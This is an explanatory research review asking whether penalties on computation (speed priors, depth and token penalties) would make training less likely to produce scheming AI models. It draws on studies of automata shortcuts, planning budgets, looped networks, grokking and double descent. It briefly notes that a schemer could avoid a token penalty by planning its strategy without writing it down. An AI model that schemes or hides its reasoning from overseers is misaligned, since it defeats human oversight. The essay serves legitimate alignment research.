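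A token penalty doesn't apply to anything the model does within a single forward pass. If a model has stored the product of 47 and 86 in its weights, it can write 4,042 straight away. A model that works out the answer step by step might write that 47 times 80 is 3,760 and 47 times 6 is 282, then add them. The penalty increases with each of these extra steps, but it doesn't increase with the number of products a model has stored.

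The algorithm can avoid the penalty only if it fits within a single run. Long calculations are the least likely to fit, so they are the most likely to be penalised. A schemer can also avoid the penalty if it can decide on its strategy without writing anything down.

### Networks with a fixed structure

All of these comparisons assume that training can choose between programs or circuits of different sizes. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) disputes the argument that we should expect schemers because they can have a wide variety of goals, so there are many more ways to be a schemer than not to be one. In the debate beneath the essay, one of its two authors objected that gradient descent only adjusts the numbers in a network whose structure, size and running time stay fixed, so it never searches over programs or circuits of varying length. On this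 view, speed priors and circuit priors are irrelevant.

Hubinger, who took the other side of the debate, answered that it is trivial to restrict such a formalism to algorithms of a fixed size, and that he usually does so. His opponent asked for an example and argued that experiments on how networks generalize are a better guide. Hubinger also said that he had once thought a circuit prior might rule out deceptive models but no longer did.

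The objection is strong against the idea that ordinary training contains a speed penalty. A standard network with 100 layers does essentially the same arithmetic whether its weights implement a table or an algorithm, and training doesn't reward it for finishing after ten layers. A comment on Hubinger's 2022 post makes the similar point that all networks of the same depth have about the same speed.

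That comment responded to evidence Hubinger had taken from experiments on double descent. As researchers make a network larger, its performance on new examples often gets better, then worse, then better again, and is worst when the network is only just big enough to fit its training data. If smaller networks are faster, choosing the fastest network that fits would mean choosing the worst one. The commenter objects that these experiments vary a network's width, which barely changes its speed. Hubinger answers that the problem concerns total size. He notes that networks with very different ratios of width to depth perform equally well, and takes this as a sign that developers could penalize depth heavily without losing much performance.

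Computation is still limited when running time is fixed, though. *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* points out that two networks with the same structure can have different amounts of usable computation, for example if one relies mostly on stored features and has only a small part that searches for solutions. Layers used for one thing may be unavailable for another. Carlsmith's estimate of how much scheming would hurt performance rests on this idea. In a fixed network, extra computation lowers performance instead of increasing running time, and only when the task needs all the computation available.

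Developers can also make the running time vary. One method adds an output at each of several layers of the network and trains it to answer as early as it can, so easy inputs use fewer layers. Token limits similarly encourage shorter written reasoning. The objection fails in these cases because the same network can use more or less computation, and training can favour settings that use less.

The theorems about circuits don't carry over easily to neural networks. Håstad's result is about AND and OR gates, and an artificial neuron can do more because it can add up many inputs and compare the total with a threshold. One layer of 20 neurons can compute the parity of 20 bits. The first neuron switches on if at least one bit is 1, the second if at least two are, and so on. Adding the outputs of the odd-numbered neurons and subtracting those of the even-numbered ones gives 1 if the number of 1s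 is odd and 0 if it is even. A small, shallow network can therefore represent the general solution to parity, though gradient descent may not find it.

Here is how each penalty treats a table and an algorithm that needs many steps in sequence:

| What the penalty measures | Cost to a lookup table | Cost to a deep algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Steps on a sequential machine | Low; a few more steps each time the entries double | High; every step counts |
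| Depth, gates with unlimited inputs | Two levels at any size | High; every level counts |
| Depth, two-input gates | One more level each time the entries double | High; every level counts |
| Circuit size | High; every entry adds gates | Low if it needs few gates, however deep |
| Time including wire length | Grows with the cube root or square root of the entries | Depends on depth and on how compactly it fits in space |
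| Tokens written | None if the lookup fits in one run | Every intermediate result it writes down |

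## What do small networks learn when depth or steps are scarce?

A single layer of neurons can compute the parity of 20 bits, but gradient descent may never find the weights that do it. To see what training does find when computation is scarce, several groups of researchers have trained small networks with too few layers to follow a procedure step by step, or with a fixed number of steps per problem, and then tested them on longer or larger problems. These experiments come closest to testing Hubinger's objection, but they aren't a direct test, because in nearly all of them the network's design limits its computation and training doesn't penalize a solution for using all of it.

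### A hundred moves in a few layers

A finite automaton is an idealized machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states. It reads symbols one at a time, and a rule gives its next state from its current state and the symbol. Parity needs two states, odd and even. A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it alone. A counter that moves left or right along a row of nine squares, and stays put when a move would take it off the end, has nine states. A row of five cards that each symbol rearranges in a set way has 120 states, one for each possible order.

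The obvious way to find the state after T symbols is to apply the rule T times, and each application needs the result of the one before. A recurrent neural network can work like this because it updates an internal memory once per symbol. A transformer processes all the symbols together in a fixed number of layers, usually far fewer than the number of symbols. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) investigated how transformers can still get the right answer.

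Their general method treats each symbol as a list that gives the next state for every possible current state. For parity, the list for a 1 is "even becomes odd, odd becomes even". Without knowing the starting state, the network can combine two neighbouring lists into one list of the same length that has the effect of both symbols. With eight symbols, one layer combines them into pairs, the next combines the pairs into fours, and a third covers all eight. Doubling the sequence adds only one layer, so 100 symbols need seven. Liu and colleagues prove that every finite automaton has a solution like this, and that the network's width depends on the number of states, not on the sequence length.

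Many automata need even fewer layers. For parity, one layer can count the 1s and then convert the total into "odd" or "even". Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that automata can be broken into simple parts, much as a whole number breaks into primes. For a large class of automata, the parts are counters and resettable memory cells, and a transformer needs only one layer for each. The depth then depends on the number of states and doesn't grow with the length of the sequence. The five cards fall outside this class. Liu and colleagues show that no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width can follow them over long sequences unless a standard conjecture about circuits is false.

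A network built according to the proofs gives the right state for every sequence of the length it was designed for, including sequences it has never been given. A lookup table for sequences of 100 binary symbols would need 2^100 entries, more than 10^30. Liu and colleagues exclude such tables from their proofs by letting the network's width grow only moderately with sequence length.

The seven-layer method uses less depth than the step-by-step method but more total computation. For 100 symbols, it combines two lists at nearly every position in every layer, almost 700 times in all, while the step-by-step method makes 100 updates. A penalty on depth would therefore favour the seven-layer shortcut, and a penalty on total computation would favour the step-by-step method.

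### What training found

Liu and colleagues then trained transformers similar to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 19 automata. The sequences had 100 symbols, and the networks had between one and 16 layers. Every training sequence was new and random, and no network saw more than a few million of them, so memorizing whole sequences was useless. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs got over 99% of the states right on new sequences if the network had enough layers. The best accuracies for four of them, in per cent, were:

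| Automaton | States | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row of nine squares | 9 | 92.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Turns and flips of a square | 8 | 45.6 | 98.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Quaternion group, a harder eight-state system | 8 | 31.6 | 49.2 | 60.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Orders of five cards | 120 | 7.9 | 11.8 | 19.7 | 51.8 | 99.9 |

These results come from the best runs, and typical runs were often much worse. On parity with two layers, for example, the best run scored 99.8% and the median run scored 83.0%.

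With too few layers, the networks failed even on sequences like those in training. They didn't learn the lookup table that Hubinger predicted for a strong depth penalty, because the training examples never repeated.

It is also unclear how closely the trained networks resemble the ones constructed in the proofs. Liu and colleagues found parts of some networks that behave as the proofs suggest, such as one that detects when the counter last touched the end of the row, but they don't claim a general match. For the five cards, the seven-layer construction needs layers over 14,000 units wide. The trained networks' layers were 512 units wide, so those networks must have found a more compact solution.

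### Where the shortcuts break

Liu and colleagues trained networks on sequences of 40 symbols. For parity, each symbol was equally likely to be 0 or 1. They then tested the networks on sequences of the same length with anywhere from 5% to 95% 1s. The transformers' accuracy fell sharply as the share of 1s moved away from half, and also on sequences longer than 40. An LSTM, a standard recurrent network, kept perfect accuracy in both tests.

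Liu and colleagues suspect that the transformer counts the 1s and then uses a stored rule for which totals are odd. The counting works on any sequence, but the stored rule covers only totals that came up in training. A random sequence of 40 symbols has about 20 ones. The chance of 38 or more is below one in a billion, so those totals will almost certainly never appear in a few million training sequences. When 95% of the symbols are 1s, the average total is 38. Accuracy dropped for totals that were rare in training, which fits this explanation.

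Low totals were a problem too, although they occur near the beginning of every training sequence. The network seems to have learned that a low total goes with an early position, and it made mistakes when the total was still low near the end. When Liu and colleagues randomly shifted the position numbers during training, accuracy on low totals improved a lot.

If they are right, the network contains a lookup table with about 41 entries, one for each possible total, and a general procedure that reduces any of the 2^40 sequences to one of those entries. The earlier multiplication program also combined a table with a procedure, but its table held every product it needed, while this one has gaps wherever the training data did. These networks fit neither category in the usual objection to speed penalties, which contrasts a table with an algorithm. They handle nearly all new sequences of the familiar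 type and fail when a quantity they compute internally goes outside its usual range.

Shifting the position numbers or removing them altogether also helped on longer sequences, but neither made the networks perfect. The transformer matched the LSTM on every test when Liu and colleagues made it go step by step. They had it write down the state after each symbol and read it back, and they biased its attention towards recent symbols. Writing the states without the bias brought no improvement on longer sequences, and they point out that a network can ignore the written states and use the same shortcut as before.

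The repair loses all of the shortcut's speed. A sequence of 40 symbols again takes 40 steps, one after another, and each step adds a written token. A penalty on tokens would discourage the writing that made the network reliable. A long chain of thought also doesn't guarantee a general method, since writing failed without the bias.

### A fixed budget for planning

The automata experiments limit how many layers a network has. *DNCs Require More Planning Steps* (Shamshoum, Hodos and colleagues, 2024) instead limits how long a network can work on a problem before it answers. It uses the Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC), a recurrent network that learns to write to and read from a separate block of memory cells. The DNC takes in a problem piece by piece, then gets some planning steps in which it receives nothing new but can use its memory, and then answers. Earlier researchers had given it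 no planning steps or, for harder tasks, ten.

One task was to find the shortest route between two points in a graph, which is a network of points connected by lines. The DNC read the lines one at a time, then a start and a destination, and had to list the lines along the shortest route. The training graphs had at most 75 lines. Some models always got ten planning steps, some got a larger fixed number, and some got one step for each line in the graph.

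Larger graphs also need more memory, which could have confounded the results. When Shamshoum and colleagues simply enlarged the memory from 200 cells to 1,000, accuracy fell to nearly zero because the DNC's attention spread too thinly over the extra cells. They corrected this by sharpening the attention, so a shortage of memory no longer explained failures on larger graphs.

The model with ten steps did badly on graphs larger than those in training. Larger fixed budgets helped, but giving the model one step per line worked best. Only the largest fixed budget came close, and it took about four times as much computation to train.

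Shamshoum and colleagues then gave each trained model anything from zero to 300 steps. The ten-step model worked only when it had roughly five to 15 steps. Extra steps didn't help it, so it hadn't learned a general method that just needed more time. The other model failed with too few steps, but its accuracy jumped once it had about as many steps as there were lines, and stayed high after that. It seemed to finish the problem and hold the answer until it was time to report it. Shamshoum and colleagues conclude that the two models had learned different algorithms.

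The ten-step model can't have stored its answers, since there are far too many possible graphs. The training routes were at most five lines long, so it may have learned a search that works only over short distances, like the program that checks collisions only between neighbouring spheres. This is a guess, because the study did not determine how the model found its routes.

Some models with one step per line also failed on larger graphs, so a shortage of steps was not the only cause of brittleness. These models differed from the successful ones only in the random starting point of their training, and they too worked only with the exact number of steps they were used to. Shamshoum and colleagues trained them further with a random number of extra steps, and they improved markedly. Adding the same average number of extra steps without the randomness made little difference. This suggests that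 always having to answer at a predictable moment was part of the problem. A speed penalty that leaves the number of steps open might not cause it.

The harm from too few steps also depended on the task. When the DNC read a list and had to say which item followed a given one, ten steps were enough even for long lists, and larger budgets didn't help. When it had to find the smallest polygon that encloses a set of points, the results were like those on the route task, and a budget that grew with the number of points again did best. On a harder problem, finding the fewest lines whose removal splits a graph in two, no budget gave good results on larger graphs.

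One experiment suggests that a model can learn a fast, general solution without time pressure. Shamshoum and colleagues gave a model a budget equal to the square of the number of lines, which is 5,625 steps for 75 lines. Training took so long that they stopped after 3% of the final stage. Even so, the model was more accurate on large graphs than those with smaller budgets, and it needed only a small, nearly constant number of steps to find its answer. They suggest that having to hold an answer for so long pushed the model to store the graph very efficiently. This is weak evidence because it comes from one unfinished run.

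### Networks that can keep going

The ten-step DNC could not use extra time, but other networks can, even after training with few steps. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues built networks that apply the same block of four layers repeatedly. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks of the same depth, in which every block has its own weights.

The simplest task was a running parity: for each position in a string of bits, say whether the number of 1s so far is odd. The networks trained on 10,000 strings of 32 bits, and both repeating and ordinary networks scored over 99% on new strings of that length. On 40-bit strings, a repeating network with 44 layers scored 31.0% and an ordinary one 24.8%. Running the repeating networks for longer raised their accuracy on longer strings to over 90%. Schwarzschild and colleagues also tried adding layers to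 ordinary networks, up to 528, but the best result was 53% on 40-bit strings and 27% on 44-bit strings.

Mazes gave a similar result. After training on 9×9 mazes with 20 repetitions, the repeating networks solved about half of the 13×13 mazes, and five more repetitions raised this to over 70%. Extra repetitions helped only modestly on chess puzzles harder than those in training.

A network can therefore look brittle because it didn't have enough time. The repeating networks did poorly on longer strings until they were allowed to run for longer, with the same weights. The ordinary networks and the ten-step DNC could not improve this way. When a model fails on a hard problem under a tight limit, giving it more time helps show whether the limit caused the failure.

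Running a network for longer can also make its results worse. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, found that the earlier repeating networks broke down when they ran far beyond their training length, which they call overthinking. To prevent this, they gave the network the original problem again at every repetition, so that it couldn't be lost along the way. They also trained the network to start from a partial solution, produced by a random number of repetitions, and complete it in a random number more. This stops it from learning behavior specific to, say, the fifth repetition.

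These networks ran for at most 30 repetitions in training. Those trained on 32-bit strings solved 512-bit strings, and those trained on 9×9 mazes solved 59×59 mazes and, with a high success rate, 201×201 mazes. A limit on steps during training therefore doesn't have to produce a model that fails on larger problems.

However, repeating a four-layer block thirty times gives 120 layers of computation with only four layers' worth of weights, so the network has no room for a separate rule at each stage. This reuse of weights supplies the preference for short programs that Hubinger wanted to combine with a speed prior.

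### Transformers with a loop

Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to transformers in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*. They trained a transformer block to copy strings, compute parity and add numbers. The block repeats once per symbol for copying and parity, and once more than the number of digits for addition. They trained it only on the final answer, but it had to solve nine-bit problems in nine repetitions and ten-bit problems in ten, which encourages it to learn a step that works at any stage. The looped networks handled longer inputs better than the alternatives tested. However, the training data included the number of steps each problem needs, which developers of a general-purpose model would rarely know.

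*Beyond the Training Horizon*, a 2026 study of looped transformers, uses this type of training on inputs of length 3 to 12. It notes that the method ties together the length of the input, the number of repetitions before the answer is checked in training, and the number of repetitions at test time. Longer inputs always get more computation, so success on them doesn't show which of these mattered.

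*Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) separates longer problems from problems of the same size that need more steps. Examples of the second kind include graphs of 16 points where the search has to go two to 12 steps deep, and sums of two 32-bit numbers where the longest run of carries grows from two to 28. These problems need more repetitions of the learned step, whereas handling a longer input depends on whether that step still works at the new size. The larger mazes and longer strings in the earlier experiments changed both the input size and the number of steps needed.

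Looping helps more on some tasks than on others. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (Chen, 2026), a looped transformer could handle a graph task beyond its training range, which fixed-depth transformers could barely do. On two sequence tasks, it had no accuracy advantage, but it came within two percentage points of fixed-depth transformers with 4 to 6.4 times as many parameters. Checking the answer after every repetition, a common training method, made the larger looped networks worse at the graph task beyond their training range. Liu and colleagues succeeded with step-by-step targets, but their transformer wrote down each state and read it back.

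Simple looped models can also do better than non-looped ones on language-like data. *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (2025) compares a model that applies attention once with one that applies it repeatedly, on sequences from an artificial random language. The looped model was clearly more accurate on sequences longer than those in training.

*LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that researchers have seen overthinking again in looped transformers on very deep problems. A common remedy is to train the network to settle into a state that no longer changes. This suits a maze, which stays solved, but not a simulation, which has to keep moving forward. The same study found that one stabilizing technique still helps with simulations, and a model that used it kept working to a depth of 60 in every training run. In very small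 networks, the type of training Bansal and colleagues introduced doesn't fully prevent overthinking, according to *DART* (Tran, Phung and colleagues, 2026). *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) describes both the usual fixed number of repetitions and another approach, which draws the number at random for each training batch. The DNC experiments used random planning steps for a similar purpose.

### Limiting steps or charging for them

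A limit on repetitions and a speed penalty reward different solutions. Suppose one network searches a 9×9 maze properly in 30 repetitions, and another recognizes common patterns and answers after two. If both solve every training maze, a limit of 30 treats them equally, while a speed penalty favours the second. A network that generalizes well when trained with a limit might therefore generalize badly when trained with a penalty.

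In another respect, a limit is harsher than a penalty, which lets a model spend more steps on a hard problem if the gain in accuracy is large enough. The ten-step DNC could not do this, so its failure on large graphs may overstate the damage that a moderate penalty would do. The same applies to the transformers that had too few layers to follow five cards.

Bansal and colleagues' training does apply some time pressure. It checks the answer after a random number of repetitions, so a network that finishes early is right at more of the checks. The pressure is mild, because with a maximum of 30 repetitions, the check comes after about 23 on average. Their networks still learned methods that worked on much larger problems, so mild pressure of this type seems compatible with learning a general algorithm, at least when the network has to reuse the same few layers.

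These networks solve puzzles and have no knowledge of their developers or their training, so they couldn't scheme. The experiments therefore can't show whether scarce computation would remove scheming. They are evidence only about how scarce computation affects general methods.

Adaptive Computation Time, which Alex Graves proposed in 2016, explicitly penalizes a recurrent network for each step it takes. The network has a unit that decides when to stop, and training penalizes its "ponder time." According to Bansal and colleagues, the studies that built on this method up to 2022 mostly tested networks on the same type of data they had trained on. They mention one exception, a later method called PonderNet, which did better than Adaptive Computation Time on running parities longer than those in training. But PonderNet changed how the network decides to stop, so the comparison can't show how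 much harm the penalty itself did.

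## When does training replace a memorized solution with a general one?

A standard network takes the same time to run whether its weights hold stored answers or a rule, so something other than speed must determine which it learns. Researchers have studied this question most closely in small networks that first memorize their training examples and much later switch to a method that works on new ones. Alethea Power and colleagues described this behaviour in 2022 and called it grokking.

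### Adding on a clock with 113 hours

The standard example is modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after nine is two. Nanda, Chan and colleagues used a clock with 113 hours, on which 100 + 50 = 37 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs. Its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

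They then examined the trained network's internals and found that it adds by rotation. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and combines the angles for a and b using trigonometric identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, which gives the angle for a + b. For each possible answer c, the network subtracts the angle for c and uses the cosine of the remaining angle as a score. The correct answer scores highest because its remaining angle is zero.

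A single circle would give some wrong answers almost the same score as the correct one. On one circle that the network uses, adding 1 moves the angle by 14/113 of a full turn, so an answer that is off by 8 lands 112/113 of a turn from the correct one, which is almost the same point. It scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. The network separates them by adding up the scores from five circles that turn at different rates. If all five counted equally, the answer that is off by 8 would score about 1.4, against 5 for the correct answer.

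Nanda and colleagues checked this by deleting parts of the computation. The network did no better than chance when they deleted the five circles, but slightly better than before when they deleted everything else.

Knowing the final method made it possible to measure how much of it was present at each point in training. For the first 1,400 epochs the network memorized. From then until about epoch 9,400 the rotation method grew steadily, but accuracy on new pairs stayed low, so a developer who looked only at test scores would have missed the change. Accuracy jumped only afterwards, as the memorized part faded.

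### Why the general method wins

The switch depends on weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step unless the training examples push it back up. Nanda and colleagues' networks never switched without weight decay or a similar penalty. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why. They use "circuit" loosely, for any part of a network that carries out one method, and suppose that a memorizing circuit and a general circuit exist side by side in the same network. Training minimizes

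cost = training error + ½ × α × (parameter norm)²

The parameter norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared weights, and α sets the strength of the weight decay.

Once the network answers every training example correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by giving the correct answers higher scores. This usually takes larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. The best compromise is to produce those scores with the circuit that needs the least parameter norm to do so, which Varma and colleagues call the more efficient circuit. If the general circuit is more efficient, relying more on it and less on the memorizing circuit lowers the sum of the training loss and the weight penalty.

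The general circuit takes over late because the network learns the memorizing circuit faster. In a small simulation, Varma and colleagues removed the conditions for this late switch one at a time. When the two circuits grew equally fast, the network did well on new examples from the start. The general circuit never took over when it was less efficient than the memorizing one.

Which circuit is more efficient depends on the number of examples. A memorizing circuit has to store something for each new example, so it needs more norm to stay equally confident. The general circuit already gets the new example right and doesn't have to change. Memorizing therefore takes less norm when there are few examples, but the general circuit takes less above some critical dataset size. The crossover between the lookup table and the algorithm in the multiplication example depends on the data in the same way.

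Varma and colleagues tested this by training some networks on random answers, which they could only memorize, and others on so much data that nearly all of the score came from the rotation method. The norm needed for a given score rose with dataset size in the memorizing networks and stayed flat in the general ones. Individual runs varied a lot, and the most efficient memorizing circuits were more efficient than some general ones.

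They also predicted two effects that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported. One is ungrokking, in which a network loses a general method it has already learned. They trained a network on all the pairs until it got every pair right, then continued training it on a small subset of them. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell almost to zero, although nothing in the subset contradicted the method.

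The other is semi-grokking, in which the two circuits are so evenly matched that the network ends up with a mixture. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. Only six or more finished with a late rise to middling accuracy, 83% in one case, but the researchers hadn't been certain the effect would occur. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, still presents this account of grokking and counts both effects among its confirmed predictions.

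This account is incomplete, because other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, though it is slower and harder to produce. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself also tends toward small weights. They also point out that the switch is so sharp because modular addition has nothing in between memorizing and the general method. A language model has many circuits of widely varying efficiency that each do part of the job, so there may be no single moment when rules replace stored answers.

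### A penalty on weights is not a penalty on time

The cost formula does not include computation. The memorizing circuit and the rotation method run in the same one-layer network and take the same time, so a speed penalty would not favour either. The general method replaces the memorized one because it needs smaller weights, which makes weight decay closer to a simplicity prior than to a speed prior. Grokking therefore supports Hubinger's view that something other than speed has to rule out the lookup table.

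A speed penalty would matter if the general method took longer to run. In the earlier multiplication example, a lookup table of 32 or more pairs is longer than the algorithm, so the algorithm scores better when there is no speed penalty. A penalty of 100 bits per step raises this critical size to 594 pairs, because the table's extra length must now outweigh the penalty on the 180 steps it saves.

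Adding a penalty on computation would also make the outcome harder to predict. Varma and colleagues argue that the critical dataset size doesn't depend on the strength of weight decay, since any amount of it favours whichever circuit has the smaller norm. In their ungrokking experiments, the results for different strengths were almost the same. With both penalties, the critical size would depend on their relative strength, which developers would have to get right.

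Ungrokking suggests a further risk for developers who train a model until it has learned general methods and only then add a speed penalty. If the penalty makes training favor stored answers on the data used at that stage, further training could bring those answers back. This is an extrapolation, because none of these experiments penalized computation.

Modular addition is also an easy case because its general solution is fast. The rotation method needs only one layer, much as the shortcuts to automata replace a long chain of steps with a few parallel ones. Grokking on this task therefore gives little reason to expect that training under time pressure would find a general method that needs many steps in sequence.

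### Which comes first

Networks don't always memorize first. Several 2026 studies varied the amount of data, the size of the network or the penalty on large weights, and measured how this affected the order in which networks memorize and generalize.

Networks usually learn the general solution sooner when they have more training data. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) trained simple networks on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, in 384 combinations of settings. Networks learned the general solution about four times sooner when the share of pairs used for training was doubled. Doubling the network's width sped this up only 1.2 times and required about four times as much arithmetic per training step.

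More training data can sometimes slow learning. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) trained small transformers to fill in a six-by-six table of scores for how well two five-letter strings match. The networks learned the task in the fewest training steps with an intermediate number of examples, and more data slowed them down. Three-digit multiplication showed no such slowdown. Lee and No propose that a smaller sample contains chance patterns that make the rule easier to find, and that these patterns weaken as the sample grows. They support this explanation with experiments on simpler rules.

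The networks that So and colleagues trained also had to learn a random four-bit tag for every answer, which they could only do by memorizing it. With few examples, the networks learned the tags and the tables at about the same time. With many examples, they learned the tables first, even though a table is much longer than a tag. Learning part of the rule seems to help a network fit its training examples, so memorizing doesn't have to come before learning the rule.

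Network size matters because large networks memorize quickly. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers of many widths on division in clock arithmetic, using half of the possible pairs and varying the number of hours on the clock. They also measured how long each network took to memorize random answers containing the same amount of information. Small networks learned the general method without memorizing the training pairs first. Larger networks learned it in fewer epochs, but their memorization sped up even more, so above a certain size they memorized first.

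Comparing the two learning times predicted the network size at which the delay would begin. Across ten clock sizes, the predicted and actual network sizes were in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.988), but the actual sizes were about 32% smaller. Song and Ye also predicted that with more than about 168 hours on the clock, and so more training pairs, no network would consistently memorize first. They still found consistent delays at 173, 181 and 191 hours, but at 193, 197 and 199, no network size they tried showed a delay in all ten runs.

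Stronger weight decay makes the switch happen earlier, up to a point. In Kataria's experiments, fewer than 60% of the combinations with the weakest weight decay, 0.1, reached the general solution, but nearly all of those at 1.0 or above did. The measured weight norms fit the squared-weight account. In all 14 runs where Kataria tracked a delay, the norm was lower at the switch than at memorization, with a median of 42% of the earlier value.

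*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a formula. The delay is roughly the time weight decay needs to shrink the memorized solution to the size of the general one. If the squared norm has to fall to a tenth of its starting value and shrinks by 0.1% per step, that takes about 2,300 steps. The delays in the experiments closely followed the predicted inverse relation, so doubling the weight decay halves the delay. The theory covers only a middle range of decay strengths. If the decay is too weak, the memorized solution barely shrinks, and if it is too strong, training can't reach the general one.

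Kataria conjectures that below a critical strength of weight decay, memorization is stable and the network never switches to the general solution. That would conflict with Varma and colleagues, who expect the strength to affect only how long the switch takes. Kataria stopped every run at 150,000 steps, so a network that needed longer would look the same as one that would never switch. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) also found that weight decay largely determines whether and when the switch happens, while depth and other design choices mostly affect how stable and fast training is.

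Penalizing the signals inside the network can work better than penalizing its weights. Tiwari, Chauhan and Singh (2026), in *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization*, added a penalty that keeps each layer's output near a fixed overall size:

| Network and task | Without the signal penalty | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network, modular arithmetic | 15,540 epochs | 2,460 epochs |
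| Transformer, modular arithmetic | 8,000 epochs | 5,200 epochs |
| Small language model, three-digit addition | 22,500 steps | 9,800 steps |

The networks in the first two rows already had strong weight decay. With weak weight decay and no signal penalty, the simple network still got only 1.7% of new pairs right at the end of training. A developer worried about memorization could combine a speed penalty with one of these norm penalties, but these studies don't show how the two would interact.

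### Double descent

Hubinger's other experimental evidence in *Musings on the Speed Prior* is double descent, a pattern across networks of different sizes rather than within one network. As networks get larger, their errors on new examples fall, rise to a peak and then fall again. The peak comes around the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can only just fit every training example.

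Curve fitting gives some intuition. Suppose ten measurements lie near a straight line but contain small errors. A line, which has two adjustable numbers, misses most points slightly but predicts new ones well. Exactly one polynomial with ten adjustable numbers passes through all ten points, and it often swings wildly between them. With a thousand adjustable numbers, countless curves pass through all ten points, and a preference for small numbers can pick out a smooth one.

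Hubinger's *Inductive biases stick around*, a follow-up to an earlier post on double descent, explains the second fall in test error in a similar way. At the threshold, so few solutions fit the data that the inductive biases of training have almost no effect on which one is found. In a larger network, more solutions fit the data, so these biases can lead training to a good one.

He expects a strong penalty on size to select badly because the smallest network that fits the data is at the threshold.

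The commenter replies that these experiments vary width and so barely change running time. This is right, because parallel hardware can do a wider layer's extra arithmetic at the same time. Hubinger accepts a version of this reply. He still applies his argument to penalties on total computation but not to penalties on depth, which he says means giving up half of the possible speed priors. That half includes circuit size, which he calls, in the same post, the best way to avoid tuning the balance between speed and simplicity. His own evidence therefore counts most against the penalty he finds most promising.

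Even for total computation, the smallest network that fits isn't always the worst. Song and Ye estimate that their transformers can store about 0.785 bits per parameter, so memorizing the training answers on the clock with 113 hours would take about 55,000 parameters. The smallest networks that got nearly every training pair right were slightly smaller than this, and they also got nearly every new pair right. They were too small to store all the answers, so they had to learn the rule to fit the data. But modular arithmetic has an exact rule and no errors in its data, while most real data is noisy, and Hubinger attributes the peak partly to networks that fit the noise in their examples.

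Hubinger defends depth penalties by citing studies that found similar performance across many ratios of width to depth. These suggest that developers could make networks somewhat shallower without losing much performance. But depth can still matter, since the transformers that tracked the order of five cards needed 16 layers to do it reliably. Such studies also usually test models on the same kind of data they were trained on, where a shallow network with narrower rules could do equally well. Song and Ye also varied depth, but got only two usable comparisons.

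The peak also probably doesn't matter for the largest language models, because it occurs only when a network can fit its training data exactly. A model with a trillion parameters that could store 0.785 bits in each would have less than a tenth of a bit for each token in a training text of ten trillion tokens. The token count is illustrative and the storage figure comes from tiny networks, but the gap is large enough to suggest that such a model can't memorize all its training text. A commenter on *Inductive biases stick around* points out more generally that growing the dataset while holding the model's size fixed leads back to the ordinary situation, in which more data helps. In that situation, a smaller model is less capable, but it isn't at a peak of errors. Later stages of training often use far fewer examples, though, and a large model may fit those exactly.

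Another commenter argues that double descent appears only when researchers train for far longer than necessary. If they stop as soon as results on a separate set of examples stop improving, larger models do steadily better and the peak disappears. Stopping early avoids one kind of memorization, but it can also leave a network with a memorized solution that more training would have replaced. It would have ended Nanda and colleagues' training during the long plateau, when the network had only partly built the general method and still failed on new pairs.

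A developer can penalize computation without using a small network. A large network trained to answer after ten of its 100 layers still has all its weights during training, and weight decay still acts on them. Double descent is evidence about networks with few parameters, so it gives little guidance about large networks that learn to use only some of their layers.

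## Do large models rely on stored rules, and how do they fail on unfamiliar inputs?

A language model that must answer immediately gets a single pass through its layers. GPT-J, an open model from 2021, has 28 layers, and Meta's Llama3-8B, from 2024, has 32. Schoolbook addition takes one step per column, and each column may need the carry from the one before, so a method with fewer sequential steps fits more easily into one pass. Several teams have examined the internal workings of language models to see which methods they use.

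Nobody trained these models under an added speed penalty, so the studies show which solutions a fixed depth allows, but not what a penalty on computation would cause.

### Many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) add, subtract, multiply and divide. They tested the models only on numbers that a model reads as a single token, which for Llama3-8B means whole numbers up to 1,000.

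To find which components matter, the researchers ran a model on one problem, replaced one component's signal with its signal from a different problem, and measured how much the answer shifted. In Llama3-8B, a small set of components accounted for 96% of the model's performance on problems it gets right. The correct answer became readable from the model's internal signals around layer 16, halfway through. In later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce it.

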